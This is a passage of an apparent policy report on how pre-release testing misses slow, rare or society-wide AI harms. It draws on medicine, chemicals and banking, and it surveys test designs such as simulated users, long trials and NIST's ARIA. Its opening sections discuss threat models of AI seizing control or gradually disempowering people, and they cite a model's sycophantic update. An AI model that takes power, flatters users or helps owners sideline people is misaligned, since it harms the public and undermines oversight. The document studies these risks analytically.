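People might not notice the change, because they could be growing richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people control fell from all of it to a fifth, they would still have twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities such as food and land.

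In a simplified economic model where AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. This curve comes from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast based on data. If it were right, anyone who relied on wages as a warning sign would see no sign of trouble until shortly before the collapse.

The argument as a whole is a conjecture. AI has not replaced most human labour, and total employment in the US payroll data grew after ChatGPT's release. The comparison with oil states is evidence that a government's source of income can affect how it treats its citizens, but it doesn't establish that the loss of influence is inevitable or permanent. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

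### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to cope with shocks, until one it could once have survived causes a collapse.

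For example, years of AI-generated falsehoods might leave few people willing to believe official statements. An AI-assisted cyberattack might then shut down several banks for a day. Customers who would have waited if they trusted institutions might not believe that their money was safe, and a rush to withdraw it could bring down other banks. Testing the model that produced the falsehoods or the one that helped with the attack would not account for the loss of trust that connected them.

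This kind of damage is hard to measure because a weakened society may look healthy until a shock tests it. The damage could therefore become hard to undo without any visible sign. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different process, which disempowers a society without a shock or a collapse. That society might still have low crime and a growing economy.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), like Kasirzadeh, argues that the combined effect of several harms could be much worse than their sum. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. That possibility would also matter in the bank example, because good AI defences might prevent the attack.

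### Whether people would notice and resist

Critics doubt that people would let either process continue unopposed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes the danger grow but neglect feedback that would slow it. People who see AI taking their jobs or their influence may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and the resulting conflict could change how the technology develops. Jedlička accepts that gradual harm is possible but thinks these scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as passive.

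Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but reply that companies and countries that limit their use of AI may lose out to those that don't, and that companies enriched by AI can spend money to weaken opposition. This explains how resistance could fail but isn't evidence that it would. Jedlička in turn relies on historical comparisons, which he describes as mainly a guide to recurring patterns. The dispute depends largely on whether people would object while they still had enough economic and political power to be heard.

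*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but fear they would matter less if politicians relied on AI to write laws that citizens could no longer understand.

Another objection is that people might be right to hand some decisions to AI. The online essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that AI systems that shared human aims could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent people, and that refusing to let them could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about a case where every AI system does what its owner asks. If the owner is a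 company or government that no longer needs people, an obedient system could still help it neglect them.

People can hand over a decision and still be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a hospital that lets AI schedule its operations has not permanently lost control as long as its staff could take over again. If it dismisses every scheduler and discards the old procedures, taking over becomes harder but is still possible. None of these papers reports a measured case of a whole society permanently losing its influence because of AI.

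### Published model weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may become irreversible within minutes, before any study of the model's users could finish. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes the weights loses this option as soon as someone else copies them.

Suppose 200,000 people download a model, and six months later researchers discover that it gives dangerously good advice on making a weapon. Even if 99% of those people delete their copies, 2,000 copies remain. An attacker needs only one of them, and each owner can make more.

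The remaining copies matter less for harms that depend on wide use. If researchers found that an open-weight model made its users dependent, the developer could publish a better version and websites could stop offering the old one. Most people and businesses would probably switch.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can switch the model off, but that does not undo the effects the model has already had. For example, it would not reopen a training scheme that employers closed while they were using the model.

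## What have short safety tests missed in medicines, chemicals and finance?

It is too early to know how long the slow harms of AI will take to discover, but there are records of how long it took for older technologies. Medicines are the closest comparison, because companies must test new drugs on people before selling them and regulators track what goes wrong afterwards. Some harms from chemicals and banking could not have been found by testing any one person or company.

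### How long companies test a new drug

In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should try a drug before approval if patients will take it for more than six months to treat a non-life-threatening condition. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) puts the total at about 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year.

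These numbers are large enough to measure a side effect that about 1 in 100 patients has within three months. Regulators do not expect them to reveal one that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. If none of the 100 patients studied for a year has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. Delayed effects are especially easy to miss. If a drug harmed 1 patient in 200, and only after six months, there would be a 61% chance that none of those 100 patients would be harmed.

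The regulators settled for these numbers because most known side effects first appeared within a few months. They admitted the evidence on timing was incomplete. They ask for larger or longer trials when animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed effect.

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved between 2001 and 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. According to the abstract, reprinted by katheride in the medical library blog *Hot Topics*, 71 of the products (32%) had at least one safety event after approval, and the median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

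Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Another 61 were new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), and 59 were safety announcements. The 32% figure also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, but it includes every new warning on a label. Under Downing's narrower definition, at most 12 of those drugs would count.

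Some problems take much longer to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction.

### A painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Stomach examinations had found fewer ulcers in patients taking rofecoxib than in those taking ibuprofen. About 5,000 patients had taken rofecoxib before approval, more than three times the number in the guideline. FDA official Sandra Kweder told the US Senate that the data from these patients did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004).

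David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the same agency, gave the hearing a different account. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004), he said that a Merck study done before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack at a low dose. If that result was sound, a test before release had detected the danger, and the failure was that nobody acted on it.

After approval, Merck ran the VIGOR trial to confirm rofecoxib's benefit to the stomach. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The article on the trial reported a risk of heart attack 4.25 times as high with rofecoxib as with naproxen. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reports that the article left out three heart attacks that at least two of its authors knew about, and that including them would have raised the figure to 5.0.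 Merck replied that these heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance.

Merck attributed the gap to naproxen protecting the heart. VIGOR could not test this, because no group took a placebo. A fivefold difference could mean that rofecoxib multiplied the risk by five, that naproxen cut it by four-fifths, or some combination. The European Medicines Agency had already cautioned in its guideline that comparing two active drugs does not directly measure the risk of taking neither. But a placebo would have left people with severe arthritis in pain, and Kweder thought they would have dropped out.

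*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports on a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. In the trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

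Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, wrote that researchers had discovered the risk "only by happenstance". Kweder credited the FDA, which had required Merck to watch for heart problems in all its long trials. Both accounts are partly true, because Merck designed the trial for another purpose but kept the careful records of heart problems that made the finding possible.

Rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk at first seemed to begin only after 18 months of treatment, which would make it a slow harm. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the original article, and the journal's statistical consultant wrote that the data did not show that shorter treatment was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006). Merck stood by the 18-month figure. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk did not change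 substantially over time, which fits an early increase.

Rofecoxib is therefore better evidence about sample size than about duration. If 5,000 people took it for six weeks and had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at the rate seen in the bowel trial, about nine would have one, compared with four or five if they took a placebo. That difference could easily be chance. Over three years, the numbers would be about 225 and 117. An individual doctor would also have struggled to notice the increase, because many patients have heart attacks without taking rofecoxib.

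### A hormone that harmed the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a clearer case of slow harm. Doctors in the United States prescribed this synthetic oestrogen to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 because they believed it prevented miscarriage. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million American mothers and children were exposed.

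Manufacturers did little testing of diethylstilbestrol (DES) before they sold it, and one recommended it for all pregnancies. Ibarreta and Swan report in *The DES story* that nobody ran long-term toxicity tests and that the early trials in pregnancy had no control groups. Researchers had reported since 1938 that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals. In the early 1950s, two randomised trials found that it did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors continued to prescribe it for almost 20 years.

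Doctors discovered the harm through a rare cancer. In 1970 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital described seven young women with a vaginal cancer that the hospital had never seen at that age. A year later they reported that the mothers of seven out of eight patients had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed women would be among the eight patients would be about one in 2.3 million. Seven months after that report, the FDA warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy.

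A study of 40 people was enough because the cancer was almost unknown in young women and the effect was very large. The discovery also depended on luck. Ibarreta and Swan point out that the hospital had many exposed patients because researchers had carried out early DES experiments there. If the seven women had gone to different hospitals, doctors might never have made the connection.

The cancer affected only about 1 in 1,000 of the daughters, but it led researchers to much more common harms. The National Cancer Institute reports that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had had a premature delivery, compared with 18%. Infertility and premature births have many other causes, so a doctor who saw one case had little reason to suspect a drug the patient's mother had taken decades earlier.

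Other countries acted more slowly. French authorities added a warning about pregnancy in 1977, and the drug was reportedly still used in Spain as late as 1983. Companies now have to test new drugs much more thoroughly for toxicity and show that they work. A longer trial that followed only the mothers would still have missed the harm to their daughters. Researchers are now studying the grandchildren, and some results suggest slightly higher risks of cancer and birth defects, though the numbers are small.

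### Refrigerants that were safe to breathe

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did their main damage far from the people who used them. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if a refrigerator leaked. To show that CFCs were safe, Thomas Midgley, who led the work, publicly inhaled the vapour of one and blew out a candle with it, without being poisoned or igniting it.

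CFCs are safe to handle because they react with very little. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules in the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

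The wide use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) severely damaged the ozone layer through decades of emissions from millions of refrigerators and spray cans, although one leaking refrigerator has no measurable effect. Even a toxicity trial with a million volunteers would have missed this harm, because it would have measured only effects on the volunteers.

In 1973 James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in air over the Atlantic, wrote that their presence was no conceivable hazard. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from the chemistry that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. They could measure the loss because the station had been recording ozone since the 1950s.

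Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later to phase them out. Production has almost ended. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment. The recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for decades. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

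### Insecticides tested on single bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often coat onto seeds. The chemical spreads through the growing plant, and small amounts reach the pollen and nectar that bees collect. Companies began selling neonicotinoids in the early 1990s. In the standard first test for pesticides, researchers gave adult honeybees a dose and counted how many died, usually over two to four days.

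A bee can survive that test and still be unable to find its way home. In 2012 French researchers attached radio tags to honeybees and found that those given a small dose of one neonicotinoid were more likely to get lost. That year, British researchers fed another neonicotinoid to bumblebee colonies for two weeks, then moved the colonies outdoors for six more. They produced 85% fewer queens than untreated colonies. Only new queens survive the winter and start colonies in spring, so losing queens matters more than losing the same number of workers.

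The navigation problem was an out-of-scope harm. Testers could have found it in a day or two, but the standard test measured only deaths. Finding the loss of queens required a longer study of whole colonies. In 2013 the European Union restricted three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned their use outdoors. Its food safety agency also proposed tests that covered long-term exposure, larvae and other bee species, but member governments disagreed about them for years.

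### Banks that looked sound one at a time

Before 2008, financial regulators mainly checked whether each bank had enough capital, the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. In June 2007 Britain's regulator approved a method of measuring risk that let the mortgage lender Northern Rock hold less capital. The bank announced a higher dividend the next month. In September, customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock had relied on borrowing from financial markets, which had stopped lending to it and many other banks at the same time.

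Banks can also cause a crisis when each prudently sells securities to protect itself. Suppose ten banks each hold $100 billion of the same securities and $8 billion of capital, and the price falls by 0.5% whenever one of them sells $10 billion of the securities. A regulator who examined a single bank would calculate that such a sale costs it about $0.5 billion, which it can easily afford. But if all ten banks sell, the price falls by 5% and each loses about $5 billion, most of its capital.

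This is another harm of wide use, and regulators responded by testing many banks against the same shock. In 2009, US authorities calculated how the 19 largest bank groups would fare over two years of deep recession, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The test did not fully include how each bank's reactions would affect the others.

The Bank of England ran an exercise in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. Each firm described how it would react to a market shock. The Bank then worked out the combined effect and asked the firms to respond again. Some funds had planned to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them, which could not have been found from either side's plan alone.

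### Whether the repairs work

Each repair extends testing in a different way and has its own weakness.

| Case | Kind of harm | Repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Rare harm | Studies and searches of health records after approval | People who take a drug differ from those who do not |
| DES | Slow harm | Longer toxicity tests; follow-up of exposed families | Follow-up takes decades |
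| CFCs | Harm of wide use | Atmospheric measurements; international limits | Someone has to know what to measure |
| Neonicotinoids | Out-of-scope harm | Laboratory tests followed by trials in cages and open fields | Field trials are often too small |
| Banks before 2008 | Harm of wide use | Stress tests of many firms together | They cover only the chosen scenarios |

Regulators often require studies after approval, but these vary in quality. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 had at least one required study. Yet *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of the same 110 had no required or agreed new clinical study. Both figures can be correct because a required study doesn't have to be a new trial in patients.

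Regulators may learn little even from a required study of patients. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients reported a health problem, but researchers could not tell how many of these problems the drug had caused. The study reported no significant new safety information.

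Reports from doctors and patients work best for unusual events. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database helped reveal the problem, and health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Such reports cannot show how common a side effect is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

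The FDA's Sentinel system is meant to fill that gap. After the rofecoxib scandal, Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies and told it to build a system for monitoring health records. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same computer program, and they return summary results. Researchers can then count how many people took a drug and how many became ill, and compare the results with those for people on another treatment.

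The FDA used the system's pilot version early on to study dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The agency had received many reports of serious bleeding, but a search of health records found no higher rate than with the older drug warfarin. The reports may have reflected the attention that doctors give to a new drug. The search corrected a false impression but did not settle the whole question. In 2014 a larger FDA study of older patients found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

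These systems have not spread far into AI, even in medicine. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

Field tests of pesticides are more realistic than laboratory tests but can be too small to detect harm. If honeybee colonies naturally vary in size by about 30% (one standard deviation) and an insecticide shrinks them by 7% on average, researchers would need about 290 treated and 290 untreated colonies to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need even more if they placed many colonies on each field, because colonies on the same field share weather and food. In 2011 the biologist James Cresswell calculated that published field trials reporting no effect of neonicotinoid insecticides on honeybees were too small to detect the effects he expected from laboratory studies.

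Even larger trials can give different results in different places. In a 2017 experiment across three countries, neonicotinoid seed coatings harmed honeybee colonies in Hungary and Britain but had some positive effects in Germany. A company or regulator that had tested only in Germany would have missed the harm in the other two countries.

The record of stress tests is mixed too. The American test of 2009 probably helped restore confidence, but the government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it, so nobody can separate the two effects. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had not yet been required to take the Federal Reserve's test, but it might have passed, because the main scenarios at the time assumed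 that interest rates would fall.

### False alarms and the cost of waiting

A longer test also delays good products. Suppose nine out of ten new drugs each save 500 lives a year, and the tenth causes 2,000 deaths a year for five years before anyone finds out. Testing all ten for two more years would prevent 10,000 deaths if it exposed the bad drug, but 9,000 people would die waiting for the others. If the bad drug were half as deadly, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

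Real figures for such a calculation are hard to get, but Downing and colleagues' results offer some guidance. Only three of 222 products left the market for safety reasons, so a longer wait for every product would mostly have delayed ones that regulators still consider worth using. Products with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA act on earlier evidence, had 2.2 times as many later safety events as others. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest, perhaps because their evidence was often simple to judge.

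Regulators can also react to a danger that later evidence does not confirm. In 2007 an analysis of many trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, and in 2010 the FDA severely restricted it. Three years later the agency lifted most of the restrictions, after a re-examination of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. Meanwhile, the FDA had begun to require evidence on heart risk for all new diabetes drugs. The resulting trials were large and expensive, but some showed that newer drugs protected the heart, a benefit that shorter trials had missed.

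Withdrawing a product can be a mistake even when the harm is real. Rofecoxib caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers, and in 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that it could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. Some European farmers who lost access to neonicotinoids sprayed older insecticides instead, and many British farmers stopped growing oilseed rape, partly because beetles were destroying it. Withdrawing DES involved no such trade-off, because the drug did not prevent miscarriages.

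### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is easier to test than medicines in some ways. A developer can run a million test conversations in less time than it takes to recruit patients for a trial, without risking anyone's health. It can also record how people use its product and update it for all of them on the same day. But three other differences make it much harder to apply the methods that work for drugs to AI.

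A drug stays the same while researchers study it, but AI models can change within weeks. The rofecoxib that patients took in 2004 was the same compound as in 1999, so a five-year-old trial still applied to it. Harms took a median of 4.2 years to emerge for the drugs in Downing and colleagues' study. If a chatbot's harms took that long, the model responsible would probably have gone out of use long before then.

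A drug also has a main use and a dose. Researchers gave patients in the bowel trial 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day and could compare that with 50. Minutes of chatbot use are a poor equivalent of a dose, because half an hour a day might mean help with tax forms for one person and a romance for another. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers design generative AI for an open-ended range of uses. Drug regulators also based their choice of 100 patients for a year on what they knew about when side effects usually begin. Nobody has a comparable record for chatbots, so copying the regulators' number would give false precision.

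The cases from chemistry and finance resemble AI's wider effects more closely, but they were also easier to monitor. Scientists could track the damage from CFCs by measuring one gas, ozone, and a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals. Bank regulators know which firms to examine and can demand their accounts. No single measurement captures AI's effect on skills, jobs and public knowledge, and an AI developer may not know which businesses have built its model into their products.

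Other people can also alter an AI model after its release. A doctor can prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose but cannot change the compound. A business can add its own instructions and tools to a model, and anyone who has the weights can retrain it. A regulator who approved the original model would not have tested the altered versions that many people use.

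## How could tests before release be designed to detect more?

Regulators extended their tests of medicines and banks to cover more people, longer periods or many firms at once, and AI developers could extend their own tests in similar ways. The designs range in effort from a written forecast, which a few people could finish in a week, to a release in which whole towns wait months for access.

### Forecasts that someone scores later

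Before a release, a developer could publish probabilities for specific social effects and let an outsider check them afterwards. Each forecast needs a measure, a date and a source of data, because nobody can score a vague claim that AI "may disrupt junior jobs". For example, the developer could forecast a 20% chance that, within a year of release, employment of young people in the US occupations most exposed to AI falls by more than three percentage points relative to the least exposed.

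A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast would score 0.64 if employment fell that far and 0.04 if it didn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because unlikely events sometimes happen, it takes dozens of forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

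Forecasts can cover any harm that someone can define, including job losses and market concentration. By publishing a forecast, a developer commits to a stated expectation and tells others which data to start collecting, though the forecast doesn't itself detect harm. Some of the best evidence that such forecasts can help comes from competition policy, where simulations identified the mergers with large effects on prices. In AI, the UK AI Security Institute made a forecast about its simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra disproved within the year, but that forecast concerned a capability. Developers do not appear to publish similar forecasts of social effects.

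A developer that chose its own forecasting questions could pick easy ones, so outsiders should choose them. A deeper problem is that estimating a model's effect takes two forecasts, and only one can be scored. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a fall in youth employment at 20% if it releases the model and 15% if it doesn't. The five-point difference is its estimate of the model's effect, but once the model is released, the 15% forecast can't be scored because nobody will see what would have happened without the release.

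### Simulated people

Language models can also simulate the people a product might affect. A researcher gives the model a person's age, education and other characteristics, describes a situation and asks how that person would respond. The researcher can also build a more detailed "digital twin" of a real person from interviews or earlier survey answers. A developer could simulate thousands of users in a day and try many versions of a product on them.

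Simulated people often respond in the same direction as real people, but they also respond when real people would not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

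Suppose a developer simulates 100 possible effects of a chatbot, of which 20 are real. At those rates, the simulation would flag 16 of the real effects and 66 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of the flagged effects would be real, the same share as among all 100. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the rates are the highest for any model tested and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

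Simulations also tend to overstate effects. Two large comparisons cited by Hullman and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effect sizes, and in both the simulated effects were too large. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each human response in a survey experiment into a prompt and analysed the models' answers in the same way as the people's. Several effects were in the same direction as in the human data, but their size varied from model to model. A developer that used simulated effects to plan a trial with people would probably recruit too few participants. If the simulated effect were twice the true one, the trial would have a quarter of the participants it needed.

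Researchers disagree about how well a model can imitate a particular person. In one study described by Hullman and colleagues, digital twins of 1,000 people matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that models still don't imitate individuals faithfully when given richer descriptions of them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research in which simulated answers misrepresented differences between groups, and a study in which models' answers changed with the order and labels of the options. These errors matter most when a harm falls on a small group.

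Hullman and colleagues see two sound uses for simulation: choosing which hypotheses and designs to try on people, and statistical calibration, which corrects simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones. Suppose 10,000 simulated users have an average loneliness score of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4. Researchers also question 500 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and find that their answers are on average 0.3 lower than the simulated answers for those people. Subtracting this difference from 2.4 gives a corrected estimate of 2.1.

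The benefit of simulation depends on how strongly simulated answers correlate with real ones. With a very large simulation and the best weighting, a correlation of 0.5 would make 500 real people as informative as about 667, and a correlation of 0.2 would make them as informative as about 521. In either case, the simulation would not replace months of observing real people.

### Simulated markets

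Testers can put many AI agents into one simulated market to look for harms that a single agent could not cause. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The researchers invented the customers' wishes and the businesses' products, so they can calculate the best possible purchases and measure how far the agents' purchases fall short of these.

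A developer could add a new model to such a market before release and vary the number of businesses or the models that rivals use. The developer might then find behaviour like the preference for the first offer that Bansal and colleagues observed, or the high prices that Fish and colleagues found when two pricing agents competed.

The result depends on the rules of the simulated market. Bansal and colleagues used invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, and their agents could take five actions, none of which was leaving a review or asking for a refund. In a real town, a restaurant that answered quickly but served bad food would soon have poor reviews, so the simulation may overstate the advantage of a fast reply. Researchers can add reviews, but they would still have to guess how businesses would invest, merge or close over several years, which determines market concentration.

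### Testers from the groups affected

Recruiting real testers costs more, but a small panel can be enough if it contains the right people. Suppose a chatbot's confusing instructions lead 10% of people over 75, but almost nobody younger, to make a dangerous mistake. A general panel of 200 people might include six over 75. The chance that at least one of them would make the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With 50 testers over 75, it would be more than 99%.

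In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend public red teaming, in which ordinary people look for failures that specialists may not anticipate, such as those specific to a language or culture. They also describe a procedure from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. It begins by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm, and developers can then involve those groups more closely when the possible harm is greater. Red teaming can expose testers to disturbing material, so Schwartz and colleagues want psychological protections in place before anyone enrols.

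In one part of a pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked testers to plan a meal around their own dietary restrictions or preferences (NIST, 2025). Someone with a nut allergy has more reason than a hired grader to check every ingredient. A larger version could specifically recruit people with allergies.

This design is best at finding out-of-scope harms that show up in a single session. It works less well when testers can't recognise the harm, for example when someone believes false financial advice. It also misses harms to people who never use the product, such as a job applicant whom an employer's model rejects.

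### Trials lasting weeks or months

To find gradual changes in users, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly. In a randomised trial, they would assign some people to the new product and others to a comparison, then measure outcomes such as loneliness or skill without AI help at the start, during the trial and at the end. Schwartz and colleagues call for several sessions over days or weeks, and for usage records as well as questionnaires.

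A trial that compares a new chatbot with no chatbot measures the effect of having one at all, while a trial that compares it with the previous version measures the effect of the upgrade. The second comparison is closer to the decision a developer faces, but it can miss harm that builds up over several small upgrades. A trial with all three groups could measure both effects.

The best example so far is the four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, though it had no group without a chatbot. The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that effect is 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share of people above the old average from 50% to 54%. The change would be hard to notice in one person, but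 among 100 million users it would move about four million above the old average.

With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% "power"), the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

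The trial would therefore need about 3,140 people in all. At a hypothetical cost of $200 each, it would cost roughly $630,000.

Many studies of AI's effects on people have been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list public studies of whether models help people cause harm, including some with 8, 10 or 25 participants per group. A study with 25 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% power) only if the effect is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety studies, because missing a danger can be worse than raising a false alarm. At that power, the trial above would need about 2,600 people per group.

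A trial that finds no significant effect doesn't by itself show that a product is safe. With 1,570 people per group, an estimated effect of 0.02 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which excludes a harm of 0.1. With 25 per group, the interval would run from −0.53 to 0.57, so a harm of that size couldn't be ruled out. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the result excludes it.

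Even a large trial can underestimate harm if the people the product harms are the ones who drop out. It also provides little evidence about heavy users if most volunteers use the product for a few minutes a day, and it can't detect effects that begin after it ends.

### Field tests and NIST's ARIA programme

A field test examines how people use a product in realistic conditions. NIST's programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), combines field tests with two more familiar kinds of test. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe three levels:

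1. In model testing, scripted prompts check whether an application does what its developer claims.
2. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
3. In field testing, people use it for ordinary tasks and answer questions about what they learned and intend to do next.

Trained assessors also judge the conversations. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips, or discuss television series without giving away later episodes. Each task stood in for a more serious risk. Keeping a plot secret, for instance, represented keeping dangerous biological information from a user.

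The three levels of testing sometimes gave different results. On NIST's scale, where 10 is the highest risk, one television application scored 2.3 in model testing, 3.6 in red teaming and 4.3 in field testing. A meal planner scored 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8. The scripted prompts in model testing made the television application look safer than ordinary use did in field testing, and made the meal planner look more dangerous. The scripts contained only three prompts about television and eight about meals, so the scores are better evidence that the levels can give different results than of how risky either product was.

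Assessors also found the conversations difficult to judge. In one set of annotations, they decided that an application had broken its rules in 185 cases and had not in 445, and they could not decide in 111.

The pilot was not designed to find slow harms. Applications had to be resettable to the same starting state, and the plan excluded long-term modelling of users. On the questionnaire, people said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but no one followed up to see whether they did. None of the three tasks took place in a workplace, although NIST has said the programme may later cover risks to the workforce. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations. ARIA is not a certification scheme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes, so a poor result does not prevent a release.

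### Trials of whole workplaces

Researchers could study how an AI assistant affects workplaces by giving it to every employee at some sites and to nobody at others. If they instead divided the staff of a single office, people with the assistant would share its answers with colleagues who were supposed to work without it. Comparing whole sites would also let researchers measure site-wide changes, such as how many trainees a site hires or how often mistakes reach customers.

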